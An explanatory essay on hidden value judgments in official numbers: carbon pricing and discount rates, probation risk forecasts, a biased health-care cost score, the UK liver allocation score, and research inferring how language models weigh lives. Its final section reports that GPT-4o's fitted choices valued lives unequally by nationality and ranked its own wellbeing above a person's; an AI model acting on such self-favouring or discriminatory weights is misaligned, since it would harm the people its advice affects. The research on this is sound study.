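3. A damage function turns the difference in temperature into money lost in each future year, for example through deaths from heat, poorer harvests and flooded buildings.
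4. A discount rate converts each year's loss into a present value, and the analysts add these up.

The first three steps are mostly factual, though very uncertain. EPA averaged the results of three damage functions. It also ran the models many times to cover the uncertainty at each step, and allowed for people's dislike of risk. A few runs with very severe damage push the figure up.

The models leave out most of the harm from changes in rainfall and from extreme weather, and the possibility that warming sets off a sudden, irreversible change. EPA acknowledged that leaving a harm out implicitly values it at zero, and concluded that its figures were probably too low.

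The fourth step has a very large effect. EPA published its results at three discount rates.

| Discount rate in the near term | Tonne emitted in 2020 | Tonne emitted in 2030 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | $120 | $140 |
| 2% | $190 | $230 |
| 1.5% | $340 | $380 |

Lowering the rate by a single percentage point nearly triples the damage, with the same climate and the same economy.

### The Ramsey formula

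Many economists build the discount rate from the formula behind the UK's Green Book rate, which the Cambridge mathematician Frank Ramsey published in 1928:

*r* = δ + μ*g*

The growth of consumption per person, *g*, is a matter of fact, but nobody can forecast it well a century ahead, and severe warming could reduce it.

The pure rate of time preference, δ, is an ethical choice. With δ at 1.5 per cent, the welfare of someone living in 100 years counts for about 23 per cent of the welfare of someone alive now, even if the two are equally rich. With δ at 0.1 per cent, it counts for about 90 per cent.

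Economists disagree about whether μ, the speed at which an extra dollar loses its worth as people get richer, is a matter of fact or a value judgment. If consumption grows by 2 per cent a year, people will be twice as rich in 35 years. With μ at 1, an extra dollar is then worth half as much to them as to us, and with μ at 2, a quarter as much. Estimates based on how people save, insure themselves or vote on taxes differ, and the choice of μ is partly ethical in any case.

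### Stern and Nordhaus

In 2006 the economist Nicholas Stern reviewed the economics of climate change for the UK government and called for immediate, deep cuts in emissions. The Yale economist William Nordhaus had long recommended cuts that start small and grow over time. Nordhaus argued that Stern's discount rate explained most of the difference.

Stern set δ at 0.1 per cent, μ at 1 and expected growth at 1.3 per cent, which gives a discount rate of 1.4 per cent. Nordhaus set δ at 1.5 per cent, μ at 2 and expected growth at 2 per cent, which gives 5.5 per cent. At Stern's rate, $100 of damage in 100 years is worth about $25 today. At Nordhaus's, it is worth about 47 cents, so Stern's rate justifies spending roughly fifty times as much to prevent it.

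Swapping their inputs shows how much of this gap comes from values. The table gives the present worth of the same $100.

| | Growth of 1.3% (Stern) | Growth of 2% (Nordhaus) |
|---|---|---|
| δ = 0.1%, μ = 1 (Stern) | $25 | $12.50 |
| δ = 1.5%, μ = 2 (Nordhaus) | $1.80 | $0.47 |

Stern's figure would have halved if he had used Nordhaus's growth forecast, and fallen by more than 90 per cent if he had kept his own forecast but used Nordhaus's δ and μ.

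Stern set δ close to zero because he thought that being born later doesn't make anyone matter less. The remaining 0.1 per cent allows for the chance that humanity dies out. Partha Dasgupta, a Cambridge economist, accepted the low δ but objected to combining it with a μ of only 1. He argued that together they would require people today to save a far larger share of their income than any society does. This is a good reason to doubt the pair, but it doesn't show which value is wrong. Raising μ would fix the problem without treating later generations as less important.

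### Market rates and ethical rates

Nordhaus thought economists should choose δ and μ so that the formula matches the returns investors actually earn. A dollar invested at 5.5 per cent grows to about $211 in 100 years. If a dollar spent on cutting emissions prevented only $100 of damage by then, people in the future would be better off with the investment.

One objection to Nordhaus's argument is that somebody would have to set the money aside for a century and then give it to the people harmed by climate change, and nobody is doing so. His argument is strong when a government is choosing between two ways of helping future people, but much less useful for deciding how much the present generation should give up for them. Market rates come from people alive today, who are mostly saving for their own old age or their children. *Social Cost of Greenhouse Gases*, a Congressional Research Service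 briefing for members of Congress, notes that current markets do not capture discount rates between generations and that there is no consensus on the right one.

Basing the discount rate on market returns still requires choosing which market to use. Circular A-4, the White House budget office's guidance to agencies on cost-benefit analysis, offered two rates in its 2003 edition. The 3 per cent rate came from government bonds and the 7 per cent rate from the average pre-tax return on private capital. $100 of damage a century from now is worth $5.20 today at 3 per cent and 12 cents at 7 per cent.

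The EPA also fitted the Ramsey formula to market interest rates. It arrived at a central rate of 2 per cent, so its estimate of $190 a tonne doesn't depend on accepting Stern's ethics.

EPA also let its discount rates fall over time, because nobody knows what future interest rates will be. Suppose the right rate for the next century is equally likely to be 1 or 5 per cent. At 1 per cent, $100 in 100 years is worth $37 now, and at 5 per cent it is worth 76 cents. The average is about $19, equivalent to a constant rate of 1.7 per cent. Over ten years, the equivalent rate is 2.8 per cent. The rate is lower over the longer period because the value at 5 per cent shrinks almost to zero, so the value at 1 per cent determines most of the average.

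### How the official figure moved

Agencies began to price carbon regularly after a federal appeals court in 2008 sent back a fuel economy rule that had left out the value of reducing carbon emissions. The judges accepted that estimates varied but wrote that "the value of carbon emissions reduction is certainly not zero".

The table shows the main official figures since then for a tonne emitted in 2020. (They use the prices of slightly different years.)

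| Administration | Value per tonne | Harm counted | Discount rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama | $50 | Global | 3% |
| Trump, first term | $7 | Domestic | 3% |
| Trump, first term | $1 | Domestic | 7% |
| Biden, interim | $51 | Global | 3% |
| Biden, EPA in 2023 | $190 | Global | 2% |

The fall from $50 to $7 came entirely from the scope rule. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that both administrations used the same economic models (*Social Cost of Carbon*, 2020). Bloomberg Law's *Trump Administration Lowered Cost of Climate Change, GAO Finds* reports that the two figures also use the same discount rate and the same year's prices. Raising the discount rate to 7 per cent divided the figure by about seven again. The office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, a Democrat, pointed out that EPA used a value as low as $1 when it proposed to repeal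 limits on carbon from power plants (Office of Senator Sheldon Whitehouse, 2020).

The rise from $51 to $190 comes from both new science and a lower discount rate. At a rate of 2.5 per cent, the Biden administration's interim estimate was $76 and EPA's new models gave $120, about 1.6 times as much. The move from 3 to 2 per cent accounts for the rest of the rise, a factor of about 2.4. The factor of 1.6 is not purely the result of new science, because the older estimates used constant discount rates and the new ones use rates that fall over time.

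Rennert, Errickson and colleagues (2022) had already reached $185 in *Comprehensive Evidence Implies a Higher Social Cost of CO₂*. Their result supports EPA's figure less than an independent estimate would, because EPA took its population and income projections, one of its three damage functions and its approach to discounting from the same research project.

### Whether harm abroad counts

How much of the damage falls on the United States is a question of fact, but deciding whether an American regulation should count a flood in Bangladesh requires a value judgment. An analyst who leaves out deaths downwind in another state makes a similar judgment.

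The case for counting only domestic harm is that American officials work for Americans, who pay for the regulations. The Institute for Energy Research, a critic of the Obama figures, also argued that the budget office had broken its own rules by using global damage and omitting a 7 per cent discount rate. The general guidance supports this objection, but the 2003 circular also says that effects on later generations need special treatment, and the budget office said in 2015 that a 7 per cent rate was not appropriate for those effects.

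One objection to the $7 estimate is that it was too low even as a measure of harm to Americans. According to EPA, the models behind it left out many of the ways climate change affects people in the United States. A drought abroad, for example, can raise food prices at home or start a war that draws in US forces.

The other main objection is about what happens if every country counts only its own damage. Suppose there are seven equal countries, and each suffers a seventh of the $50 of damage from any tonne. A cut that costs $20 a tonne fails the domestic test everywhere, because it saves the country that pays for it only about $7. If all seven countries cut a tonne anyway, each pays $20 and avoids $50 of damage. This argument holds even for someone who cares only about Americans, but it depends on other countries responding to what the United States does. If American cuts had no effect on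 theirs, America would pay $20 to save itself $7, and the only reason to use the global figure would be concern for foreigners.

### Equity weighting

Even when damage models count harm in every country, they usually value a death in proportion to income in the country where it happens. If the value of a statistical life is $10 million in the United States, it is $1 million in a country with a tenth of the income.

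Equity weighting counts a dollar lost by a poor person for more. The usual weight is

weight = (reference income / person's income)^μ

Suppose the reference income is an American's $60,000 and a farmer abroad earns $6,000. If μ, the elasticity of marginal utility, is 1, each dollar she loses counts as $10. This weight also makes her death count the same as the American's if deaths are valued in proportion to income. The 2023 revision of Circular A-4 suggested a μ of 1.4, which makes her dollar count as about $25.

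The best argument for these weights is consistency. The Ramsey formula gives less weight to the losses of future people because they will be richer, and by the same reasoning a poor person's loss today should count for more. An economist who sets μ at 2 for the discount rate but ignores it when weighing the farmer's losses applies it only where it lowers the social cost of carbon. The formula also uses average growth, so it discounts the losses of the farmer's grandchildren as if they were rich, even if they will be poorer than Americans are now.

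Opponents answer that there are cheaper ways to help poor people. With a weight of 25, a rule that costs Americans $20 and saves the farmer $1 passes the test, but giving her the $20 would help her much more. As with Nordhaus's investment, giving her the money is a real alternative only if somebody does it. A more practical worry is that analysts who weight only the climate damage will overstate the case for a rule. If the rule raises the price of petrol, the losses of poor American drivers should count for more too.

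US agencies have mostly avoided the question of whether to use equity weights. When a government working group chose its first interim values in 2009, it excluded studies that used them, and EPA didn't use them in its $190 estimate either.

### Circular A-4 and its reversal

The November 2023 revision of the circular replaced the 3 and 7 per cent discount rates with a default of 2 per cent, based on recent returns on government bonds. It also gave agencies more room to count effects abroad and allowed them to use equity weights. Because the circular covers all major regulations, the new rate raised the value of any rule with early costs and late benefits, including rules unrelated to the climate.

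In January 2025 President Trump ordered the budget office to withdraw the revision and restore the 2003 circular. Another of his orders disbanded the group that had produced the government-wide carbon estimates. In May, Jeffrey Clark, the acting head of the White House office that reviews regulations, told agencies how to carry out the second order (Clark 2025, *Guidance Implementing Section 6 of Executive Order 14154*). He told them to consider greenhouse gases only as far as the law plainly requires, and normally only their effects within the United States. Even agencies that had to estimate emissions were not to put a money value on the damage. If a law required a money value, the agency would have to follow the 2003 circular, but Clark expected "few to none" of these cases.

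Clark reasoned that the uncertainties are too great and a dollar figure would mislead the public. He listed eight uncertainties, including future population, economic growth and whether human emissions are changing the climate at all. The eighth was which discount rate to use. That choice is partly a value judgment, like the "mortality valuation" that EPA listed among its uncertainties about air pollution. Clark could have asked agencies to show their results at several rates.

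### Repeals without a carbon price

In February 2026 EPA repealed all its greenhouse gas standards for cars and trucks. Congressional Research Service's *Clean Air Act* (2026) compares the agency's analysis of the repeal with its earlier analyses of the standards. In 2024 EPA estimated that the standards would bring net benefits of about $2.3 trillion by 2055. In 2026 it estimated that repealing them would bring anything from a net loss of $180 billion to a net benefit of $920 billion. In the later analysis, EPA put no dollar value on damage to the climate or to health from dirtier air. It also changed its forecasts of fuel prices, tax credits and demand for electric cars.

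EPA reported that the repeal would add 8.3 billion tonnes of emissions but did not price them, so a reader can apply a price to that total. The table shows the result for the scenario most favourable to the repeal, with every tonne treated as if it were emitted at once.

| Value per tonne | Climate damage | Net benefit of repeal |
|---|---|---|
| No value | Not counted | $920 billion |
| $7 | $60 billion | $860 billion |
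| $51 | $420 billion | $500 billion |
| $190 | $1,580 billion | −$660 billion |

In this scenario, the break-even value is about $111 per tonne, so someone who accepts the first Trump administration's figure, or even the Obama administration's, could support the repeal, but someone who accepts EPA's 2023 figure could not. In the least favourable scenario, the repeal loses money even if climate damage is valued at zero.

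The scenarios also differ in how much of drivers' fuel savings they include, and two leave out fuel costs after two and a half years. Resources for the Future calculated that repealing just the standards for cars and other light vehicles would cost society at least $700 billion by 2050 if all fuel savings and the harm to climate and air are counted.

EPA also argued that emissions from US vehicles are too small a share of the global total to matter. Columbia Law School's *Responding to EPA’s Claim that U.S. Motor Vehicle Emissions* (2026) replies that they make up nearly 4 per cent of global carbon dioxide emissions and do about $415 billion of damage a year at EPA's own 2023 values. A price per tonne is useful in this kind of dispute because it puts a dollar value on a small share of a very large harm.

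Even in Trump's first term, EPA did not leave the price out but used a much lower one, as E&E News' *Inside EPA’s analysis for killing the endangerment finding* points out. Readers who disagreed with the $7 could see that it covered only domestic harm and substitute their own number. The agency's 2025 proposal to repeal carbon limits for power plants also put no dollar value on climate damage, according to E&E News' *EPA leaves social cost of carbon on the cutting-room floor*, and EPA completed that repeal in September 2026. In late October the administration announced that it would also rescind the 2024 limits on methane leaks from oil and gas production (Zycher 2026, *Cue the Methane Outrage and Litigation*). EPA had produced the report with the $190 figure to support those limits.

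## Predictive scores in probation, health care and liver transplants

The official price of a tonne of carbon reflects a value judgment, and anyone can look it up and substitute another price. Value judgments are harder to find in programs that learn from past records, because training produces most of the settings. But people still decide how such a program should balance false alarms against missed cases, what it should predict and how far ahead it should look. Philadelphia's probation department, the developer of an American health-care score and the UK's transplant service each made one of these decisions, and the choice affected who got help.

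### Ten to one in Philadelphia

In 2005 Philadelphia's probation department asked the University of Pennsylvania for a way to forecast murder. About 50,000 people were on probation or parole in the city, and a typical officer supervised 150 to 200 of them, so most had only a brief meeting once a month. The department wanted to find the few who might kill and give them closer supervision, therapy and help finding work.

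*Forecasting murder within a population of probationers and parolees* (Berk, Sherman and colleagues, 2009) describes a program built from more than 66,000 past cases. It predicts whether someone on probation or parole will be charged with murder or attempted murder within two years. Only about 1 per cent were, so a program that never flagged anyone would have been useless despite being right about 99 per cent of the time.

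The researchers therefore asked officials how bad each kind of mistake would be. The officials thought it would be very bad to miss a future killer. Wrongly flagging someone troubled them much less, because it mainly meant paying for extra services, which might do the person good anyway. When the researchers pressed for a number, the officials broadly agreed that a miss was about ten times as bad as a false alarm.

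That number entered the program through its training data. The program is a random forest, made up of several hundred decision trees that sort people by facts such as age and past convictions, and whose results are combined by vote. Each tree learns from its own random sample of past cases. The researchers changed the mix in these samples to give more weight to people who had faced a murder charge, which makes the trees flag people on weaker evidence. They adjusted the mix by trial and error until there were about ten false alarms for every miss.

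The table shows the results for 33,190 cases that the researchers had kept out of the training.

| | Charged within two years | Not charged |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 147 | 2,193 |
| Not flagged | 198 | 30,652 |

About 6 per cent of the flagged people faced a charge, six times the overall rate. The program still missed more than half of all the people who faced a charge, and it wrongly flagged about 15 people for each one it flagged correctly.

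### A dispute over what the ratio means

Seed (2009), in *The use of cost information when defining critical values*, objected that making ten false alarms for every miss is not the same as treating a miss as ten times as bad as a false alarm. Under the threshold rule described earlier, treating a miss as ten times as bad means flagging everyone whose risk is above 1/11, or 9.1 per cent. The number of mistakes of each kind also depends on how common murder is and how well the program predicts it.

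The difference is large enough to change the verdict on the program. If a false alarm costs 1 unit and a miss costs 10, the mistakes in the table cost 2,193 + 1,980, or 4,173 units. Flagging nobody would have meant 345 misses, at a cost of 3,450. By the department's own ratio, it would have done better without the program. The break-even ratio is 2,193/147, or about 15. (Repeating this sum for every ratio gives roughly what analysts call a decision curve.)

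Seed did not recommend that the department flag nobody, but suspected that it had set the ratio too low. That seems likely, since officials who see a false alarm as an offer of free therapy should probably accept more than ten to catch one killer. But the calculation also assumes that a correct flag prevents the crime, and Berk and colleagues said nobody yet knew whether the extra services would do so. If the services prevented one murder in five, the break-even ratio would rise to about 75.

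The harm from a false alarm also depends on what the flag leads to. Seed took a false alarm to mean needless imprisonment, whereas the department meant closer supervision. Berk and colleagues report that Philadelphia's judges had asked for the forecasts to help them decide on bail, where a false alarm could put someone in jail. A judge would see the same flag, even though a ratio that suits allocating therapy is probably too high for bail decisions.

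### Other ratios

Forecasters have used very different ratios for other purposes. *Algorithmic criminology* (2013) describes a project that set the ratio at 20 and looked for likely victims of shootings as well as likely killers. Its forecasts produced 987 false alarms and 153 correct flags, which satisfied the officials involved. *The Role of Race in Forecasts of Violent Crime* (Berk, 2009) gives the same ratio in a footnote for a forecast of the same kind.

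Wrongly predicting that a defendant will miss a court date may be worse than wrongly predicting that the defendant will appear. *Using Regression Kernels to Forecast A Failure to Appear in Court* (2014) treats the first mistake as twice as bad as the second. It also warns that researchers who leave the usual software on its default setting treat the two mistakes as equally bad, which is rarely what the people affected would want.

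| A miss compared with a false alarm | Flag people above a risk of | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Half as bad | 66.7% | Missed court dates |
| Equally bad | 50% | Software default |
| 10 times as bad | 9.1% | Murder forecast |
| 20 times as bad | 4.8% | Forecast of killers and victims |

Someone with a 7 per cent risk is therefore flagged at a ratio of 20 and left alone at a ratio of 10.

For violent crime more generally, *Improving Fairness in Criminal Justice Algorithmic Risk Assessments Using Conformal Prediction Sets* (2020) uses a ratio of 8, and *Nested Conformal Prediction Sets for Classification with Applications to Probation Data* (2021) uses 5. According to the 2021 paper, the people consulted usually agree on a ratio quickly, but other groups might well choose a different one. Those consulted may agree quickly only because they have the same job.

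### How staffing set the ratio

In 2009 the department began to run a broader forecast for every new case. *Classifying Adult Probationers by Forecasting Future Offending* (Barnes and Hyatt, 2012) describes how the forecast sorts people into three groups. "High risk" means that the program predicts a serious offence within two years, such as murder, robbery, aggravated assault or a sexual crime. "Moderate risk" means that it predicts only lesser offences in that time, and "low risk" means that it predicts none.

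Managers again began with a ratio of 10. The resulting model put far more people in the high-risk group than the department could supervise closely, since it had capacity for only about 15 per cent of its cases. After several more attempts they accepted a model with 11,700 false alarms and 4,468 misses, a ratio of about 2.6.

Barnes and Hyatt describe this as a judgment that a miss is about 2.6 times as bad as a false alarm, but the ratio seems to reflect how many officers the department had more than how managers weighed the two errors. The managers had not decided that robbery victims mattered less than they first thought, and if the city had hired more officers, the ratio could have gone up without anyone changing their mind about harm. Seed's objection also applies here, because this is a ratio of totals. Rationing supervision in this way is reasonable, but a city council setting the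 department's budget would learn more from seeing both the ratio that managers wanted and the ratio that their staffing allowed, because the gap between them shows what more officers could do.

A longer forecast period would have turned some of the false alarms into correct forecasts. When Barnes and Hyatt tested the model on cases from 2001, 45 per cent of the people it rated high risk had committed a new serious offence within eight years. But over five years instead of two, serious offenders alone would have exceeded the 15 per cent limit. To stay within that limit, the department would have had to accept more misses than false alarms, which it refused to do.

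The ratio was at least a deliberate choice, and the researchers published it. Barnes told the National Institute of Justice, the US agency that funded the work, that balancing the errors was "not the job of the team's statisticians", because an agency's leaders have to live with the consequences. Managers therefore chose the ratio, although people on probation also have to live with the consequences.

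A probation officer who sees "high risk" on a screen can't tell from the label how often it is wrong. Only 38 per cent of the people given that label went on to commit a serious offence within two years, so it was wrong for most of them.

An accuracy figure wouldn't have revealed the ratio either. The model correctly predicted whether someone would commit a serious offence in 86.5 per cent of cases, but flagging nobody would have been correct in 90.3 per cent. Barnes and Hyatt acknowledge that the latest model may make slightly more errors than earlier ones, largely because the department had grown comfortable with a bigger high-risk group. A manager who chose by accuracy alone would have rejected a change that the department wanted.

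Officials elsewhere have also found accuracy figures misleading. Veale, Van Kleek and Binns (2018), in *Fairness and Accountability Design Needs for Algorithmic Support*, interviewed 27 people who worked on such systems for governments. One had built a model for a police force to predict car accidents. Because accidents are so rare, the model appeared 100 per cent accurate, which impressed senior managers. But only 20 per cent of the accidents it predicted happened.

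### Cost as a stand-in for need

Berk and colleagues included race among their program's inputs. They found that removing it would increase forecasting error by 2 per cent, and said citizens might reasonably accept that loss of accuracy to make the forecasts more legitimate. Removing race does much less good when the outcome a program predicts already reflects unequal treatment.

Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues (2019), in *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm*, studied a commercial score that American hospitals and insurers use to choose patients for extra help, such as a dedicated nurse and additional appointments. By industry estimates, scores of this type cover about 200 million people a year. The hospital in the study automatically put forward patients above the 97th percentile for this help and referred others above the 55th to their own doctor, who considered whether they would benefit.

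The researchers compared the scores of 6,079 Black patients and 43,539 White patients with their medical records. At the 97th percentile, Black patients had 4.8 chronic conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. A Black patient therefore had to be sicker than a White patient to get the same score.

This happened because the program predicted how much a patient's care would cost, not how ill the patient would be. Suppose two people have the same illnesses and each needs $10,000 of care a year. One lives near a clinic and gets all of it, while the other can't easily take time off work and gets $6,000 worth. A program that predicts cost perfectly will rank the first patient well above the second. In effect, it weights each illness by how much the health system spends on it. Across the whole study, Black patients had 58 per cent more chronic conditions than White patients, but their care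 cost only 12 per cent more.

Obermeyer and colleagues estimated that removing the disparity would raise the share of Black patients among those selected for extra help from 17.7 to 46.5 per cent. Their simulation replaced healthier White patients above the selection cutoff with sicker Black patients below it until the two groups were equally ill at the cutoff. A real program would achieve less because it has to predict illness. The researchers also trained two programs, and Black patients made up 14.1 per cent of the top group when the program predicted cost and 26.7 per cent when it predicted the number of chronic conditions.

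The developer repeated the analysis on its own national data and found the same problem. It then worked with the researchers to try a target that combined cost with health. This reduced the excess illness among Black patients at a given score by 84 per cent.

Cost would have been a good target for an insurer that only wanted to find its most expensive patients, but the stated goal of this score was to find people with complex health needs. Need is itself a proxy for benefit, because hospitals assume that the sickest patients will gain most from the programme. Some of them may be too ill for a nurse and extra appointments to help much, while a less ill patient who keeps missing appointments could benefit a great deal.

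The developer chose the target, and the hospitals accepted it when they bought the score. Someone who read only the stated goal would not have known that the developer had made a choice. Outsiders can rarely check such programs because companies keep them secret. Obermeyer and colleagues could do so only because they had the inputs, the scores and the patients' later health. They had to compare the scores with patients' health to find the problem, because the program predicted costs well and a comparison with actual costs would not have exposed it.

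The Philadelphia forecasts have a similar weakness, because they predict criminal charges rather than crimes. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) point out that a program can predict arrests accurately and still be quite inaccurate about who commits crimes. They cite evidence of racial disparities in arrests even for offences that different groups commit at similar rates. In Philadelphia, fewer than half of murders appeared to lead to an arrest, so some people recorded as "not charged" may have committed murder.

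### Five years with a new liver

The UK's liver score tries to predict the benefit of treatment directly. Before 2018, a donated liver normally went first to the local transplant centre, whose doctors gave it to the sickest patient with a suitable blood group and size. NHS Blood and Transplant's *National Liver Offering Scheme* explains that livers now go to adults across the whole country according to who is likely to benefit most. Two statistical models supply the Transplant Benefit Score:

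score = expected survival with this liver − expected survival on the waiting list

The models use 21 facts about the patient and 7 about the donor, including their ages. NHS Blood and Transplant counts both terms over five years, so for a patient who would live another forty years, the last thirty-five don't count.

To see what this does, suppose that people die at a constant yearly rate, *h*. Over a period of *T* years they can expect to live for

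(1 − e^(−*hT*)) / *h*

years. Let a 30-year-old's death rate be 15 per cent without a transplant and 2 per cent with one, and let a 60-year-old's be 40 and 6 per cent. (These rates are invented.) The table gives the years of life that each would gain from the same liver.

| Years counted | Gain for the 30-year-old | Gain for the 60-year-old | Who gets the liver |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.2 | 2.2 | 60-year-old |
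| 10 | 3.9 | 5.1 | 60-year-old |
| 20 | 10.1 | 9.1 | 30-year-old |

The break-even horizon is between 16 and 17 years. With a shorter horizon, the older patient comes first because she is in more immediate danger. This ranking may well be right, since the younger patient has a better chance of surviving until another liver arrives. But the horizon matters even if both would die at the same rate without a transplant. The 30-year-old's advantage is then nearly five years over a twenty-year horizon but only about five months over a five-year one, so with the shorter horizon a small difference in some other factor could outweigh it.

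Attia, Webb and colleagues (2024), in *Effect of recipient age on prioritisation for liver transplantation in the UK*, report that livers shifted from younger to older patients after the scheme began. Death rates also became more equal across ages, and fewer patients died in the short term while waiting. Critics of the scheme can cite the first result, and defenders can cite the other two. None of these results measures how many years of life the scheme has added in the long run, where a five-year limit would do most of its harm.

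There is a practical case for the limit. Barnes and Hyatt note that a ten-year parole forecast has to rely on people whose cases began at least ten years ago. Similarly, a 20-year liver forecast would depend on patients treated with older drugs and surgical techniques. But uncertainty about the later years is a poor reason to count them as zero. Analysts could roughly estimate survival in those years, for example from the death rates of patients who have already survived five years.

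Some people might want the five-year limit for a different reason, which is fairness to older patients. If every future year counted in full, a 65-year-old would rarely come ahead of an equally ill 25-year-old. A very short horizon comes close to counting lives saved, while an unlimited one counts years of life. The same choice divided people over how to value older Americans' deaths from air pollution. Five years is a compromise, but a body that chose it for fairness would have to explain why it didn't choose ten.

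Doctors and officials made the choice through a fairly open process. According to NHS Blood and Transplant's *The new National Liver Offering Scheme*, they discussed several schemes with interested groups and held a conference, where attendees favoured ranking patients by benefit. A working group then recommended the new score. *Transplant benefit-based offering of deceased donor livers in the United Kingdom* describes how the score's designers compared it with two simpler rules, one based only on survival without a transplant and the other only on survival after it. They judged the results by deaths on the waiting list and years of life.

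The five-year limit is in the technical papers, but the public description says only that the liver goes to the patient who will receive "the most benefit from it". A patient could agree with that without learning that benefit is counted for only five years. Testing the models' accuracy would not reveal the limit, because a model can predict survival over five years perfectly and contain no information about the sixth year.

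NHS Blood and Transplant defends the scheme as a way to gain more years of life from donated livers and reduce deaths on the waiting list. It updated the estimates behind the score in October 2022, but the score still counts only the first five years of survival. According to the British Liver Trust's *Your voice matters* (2025), NHS Blood and Transplant was reviewing in March 2025 whether to keep the scheme unchanged, after both positive responses and concerns. Its allocation policy from October 2025, *Deceased Donor Liver Distribution and Allocation* (2025), still offered livers through the scheme.

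### The comparison with human judgment

Designers of these systems often reply that people make the same trade-offs without stating them. Berk and colleagues argue that officials who decide without a program still forecast who is dangerous, and that ignoring their informal methods "does not make them go away". A judge who refuses bail to anyone she thinks has a 5 per cent chance of committing a violent crime is acting as if a miss were 19 times as bad as a false alarm, even if she has never thought about a ratio. Readers can dispute the ratio of 10 used in the Philadelphia forecast because it is published, unlike the judge's.

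Unstated ratios can also shift under public pressure. The Pennsylvania Gazette describes the case of Michael Ballard, who killed four people after a parole board underestimated how dangerous he was and released him. Such cases put pressure on officials to keep more people locked up, while needless detentions rarely make the news. A fixed ratio gives officials some protection from that pressure, although the managers who set it are exposed to the same news coverage.

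This is a strong argument for writing the ratio down but a weaker defence of any particular program. The Philadelphia program replaced a system in which officers did not sort most people by risk and treated nearly everyone alike, so the fair comparison is with that system. Barnes and Hyatt also cite research in which statistical forecasts usually beat human ones, but a more accurate forecast can still strike a worse balance between false alarms and misses.

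Barnes told the National Institute of Justice that the program is fairer because it applies the same criteria to everyone. Consistency protects people from an unusually harsh officer, but it also means that a badly chosen ratio affects every case, and the Philadelphia tool made almost 47,000 forecasts a year. However, a department can correct one number much faster than it can retrain hundreds of officers, provided someone notices that the number is wrong.

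The health-care score is harder to defend by comparing it with human judgment. A doctor who picked patients by hand might also overlook people who seldom come to the clinic, but she would at least know that she was looking for illness. If she used the score, she could mistakenly believe that it measured illness.

The liver score looks better when compared with the rule it replaced, which was to treat the sickest patient first. That rule also involved a judgment about time. A surgeon who followed it strictly gave no weight to how long the new liver would keep the patient alive, so even a score with a five-year limit takes more of the future into account.

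## The trade-offs language models make when asked for numbers or advice

Philadelphia's managers chose how much worse a miss was than a false alarm, and the researchers published the number. An official who asks a large language model for advice has no such number to look up. Large language models, such as the ones behind ChatGPT and Claude, are programs that learn to predict the next word in a large collection of text. Developers then train them further to give answers that people or other programs rate highly. Both stages can affect how a model weighs lives against money, but nobody sets that weight directly in either stage.

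Researchers therefore have to infer the weight from the model's answers. Suppose the river town's council gives a language model the cost of each flood plan and the number of deaths it would prevent, and the model recommends plan B. In the earlier calculation, B was the best choice if preventing a death was worth between £2.5 million and £5 million, so the advice fits any value in that range. The council could narrow the range by changing the costs and asking again, much as economists infer weights from people's past decisions. This method works only if one value fits all the answers. No value does if the model, given the same figures, recommends A in a briefing note and B in a newspaper column.

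### From forced choices to exchange rates

*Utility Engineering* (Mazeika, Yin and colleagues, 2025) is an influential attempt to infer such weights. It tested 23 models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o, in five steps.

1. They gave a model two outcomes, such as receiving $5,000 and physicists discovering a new particle, and asked which it would prefer. The model could answer only "A" or "B".
2. They repeated each question, swapping the order of the options, and recorded how often the model chose each outcome.
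3. They fitted a number called a utility to every outcome, so that outcomes the model chose more often had higher utilities.
4. They did the same for different numbers of lives in different countries, and fitted a curve to the utilities for each country.
5. They compared the curves to find how many lives in one country had the same utility as one life in another.

The third step allows for inconsistent answers by treating each utility as varying randomly around an average, μ, with a spread, σ. The chance that the model chooses outcome 1 over outcome 2 is then

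P = Φ[(μ₁ − μ₂) / √(σ₁² + σ₂²)]

Φ is the standard normal curve, which turns a gap of zero into 50 per cent and a gap of one into 84 per cent. For *N* lives in a given country, the curve in the fourth step is

utility = *a* ln *N* + *b*

where *a* is how strongly the model responds to the number of lives and *b* is how strongly it favours the country.

GPT-4o's choices implied an exchange rate of roughly ten American lives for one Japanese life. They also ranked American lives below Chinese ones, and Chinese lives below Pakistani ones. In a separate comparison of wellbeing, measured in quality-adjusted life years, the model ranked its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. The choices were fairly consistent, and in the largest models fewer than 1 per cent of the sampled sets of three outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model chooses the first over the second, the second over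 the third, and the third over the first.

If two countries have the same *a*, the exchange rate between them is e^((*b*₁ − *b*₂)/*a*), so it can be high because the country matters a lot or because the number of lives matters very little. An exchange rate of ten therefore does not necessarily mean that GPT-4o would firmly choose one Japanese person over nine Americans. A model that picks the Japanese option 60 per cent of the time when the numbers are equal, and 50 per cent of the time when the other option saves ten times as many Americans, also has an exchange rate of ten, although its choices are close to random. Such a model would be a terrible adviser, mainly because it hardly responds to how many people die.

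The question is also ambiguous. Mazeika and colleagues told the models that the options described "observations about the state of the world" and asked which implied state they would prefer. Under that wording, choosing one group does not necessarily mean letting the other die, whereas it would for a doctor with one ventilator and two patients.

### Newer models and other questions

Models other than GPT-4o also produce unequal rankings. In *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, Zhou and Ackerman (2026) repeated the forced choices with seven recent models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. The fitted utilities correctly predicted 94 per cent of the choices that the researchers had held back from the fitting. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a summary of the same work, the models rated people from sub-Saharan Africa as much more valuable than people from Western Europe,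 and atheists and Muslims as much more valuable than Christians. Six of the seven models were Chinese and the seventh, GPT-5.4 mini, is one of OpenAI's smaller models, so the result may not hold for the largest American models.

The rankings can disappear when a model is allowed not to choose. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) asked GPT-4o to compare lives in the same 11 countries on a five-point scale with "No preference" in the middle. It chose "No preference" for every pair. When they removed that option, it again ranked the lives unequally. *Mind the Gap* (2026) asked 24 models for their preferences and let them answer "equal preference" or "depends". Such answers made up 48 to 100 per cent of the total, depending on the model.

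This is a strong objection to calling the exchange rates a model's values, but it doesn't make the rates irrelevant. A model may have learned in training that "no preference" is the acceptable answer, but a dispatcher with one ambulance has to choose where to send it. A model that used nationality only to break ties would always save the larger group, so its exchange rate would be close to one, not ten. Khan and colleagues averaged the ratings and did not calculate exchange rates, so their experiment does not establish what GPT-4o would do if one group were larger.

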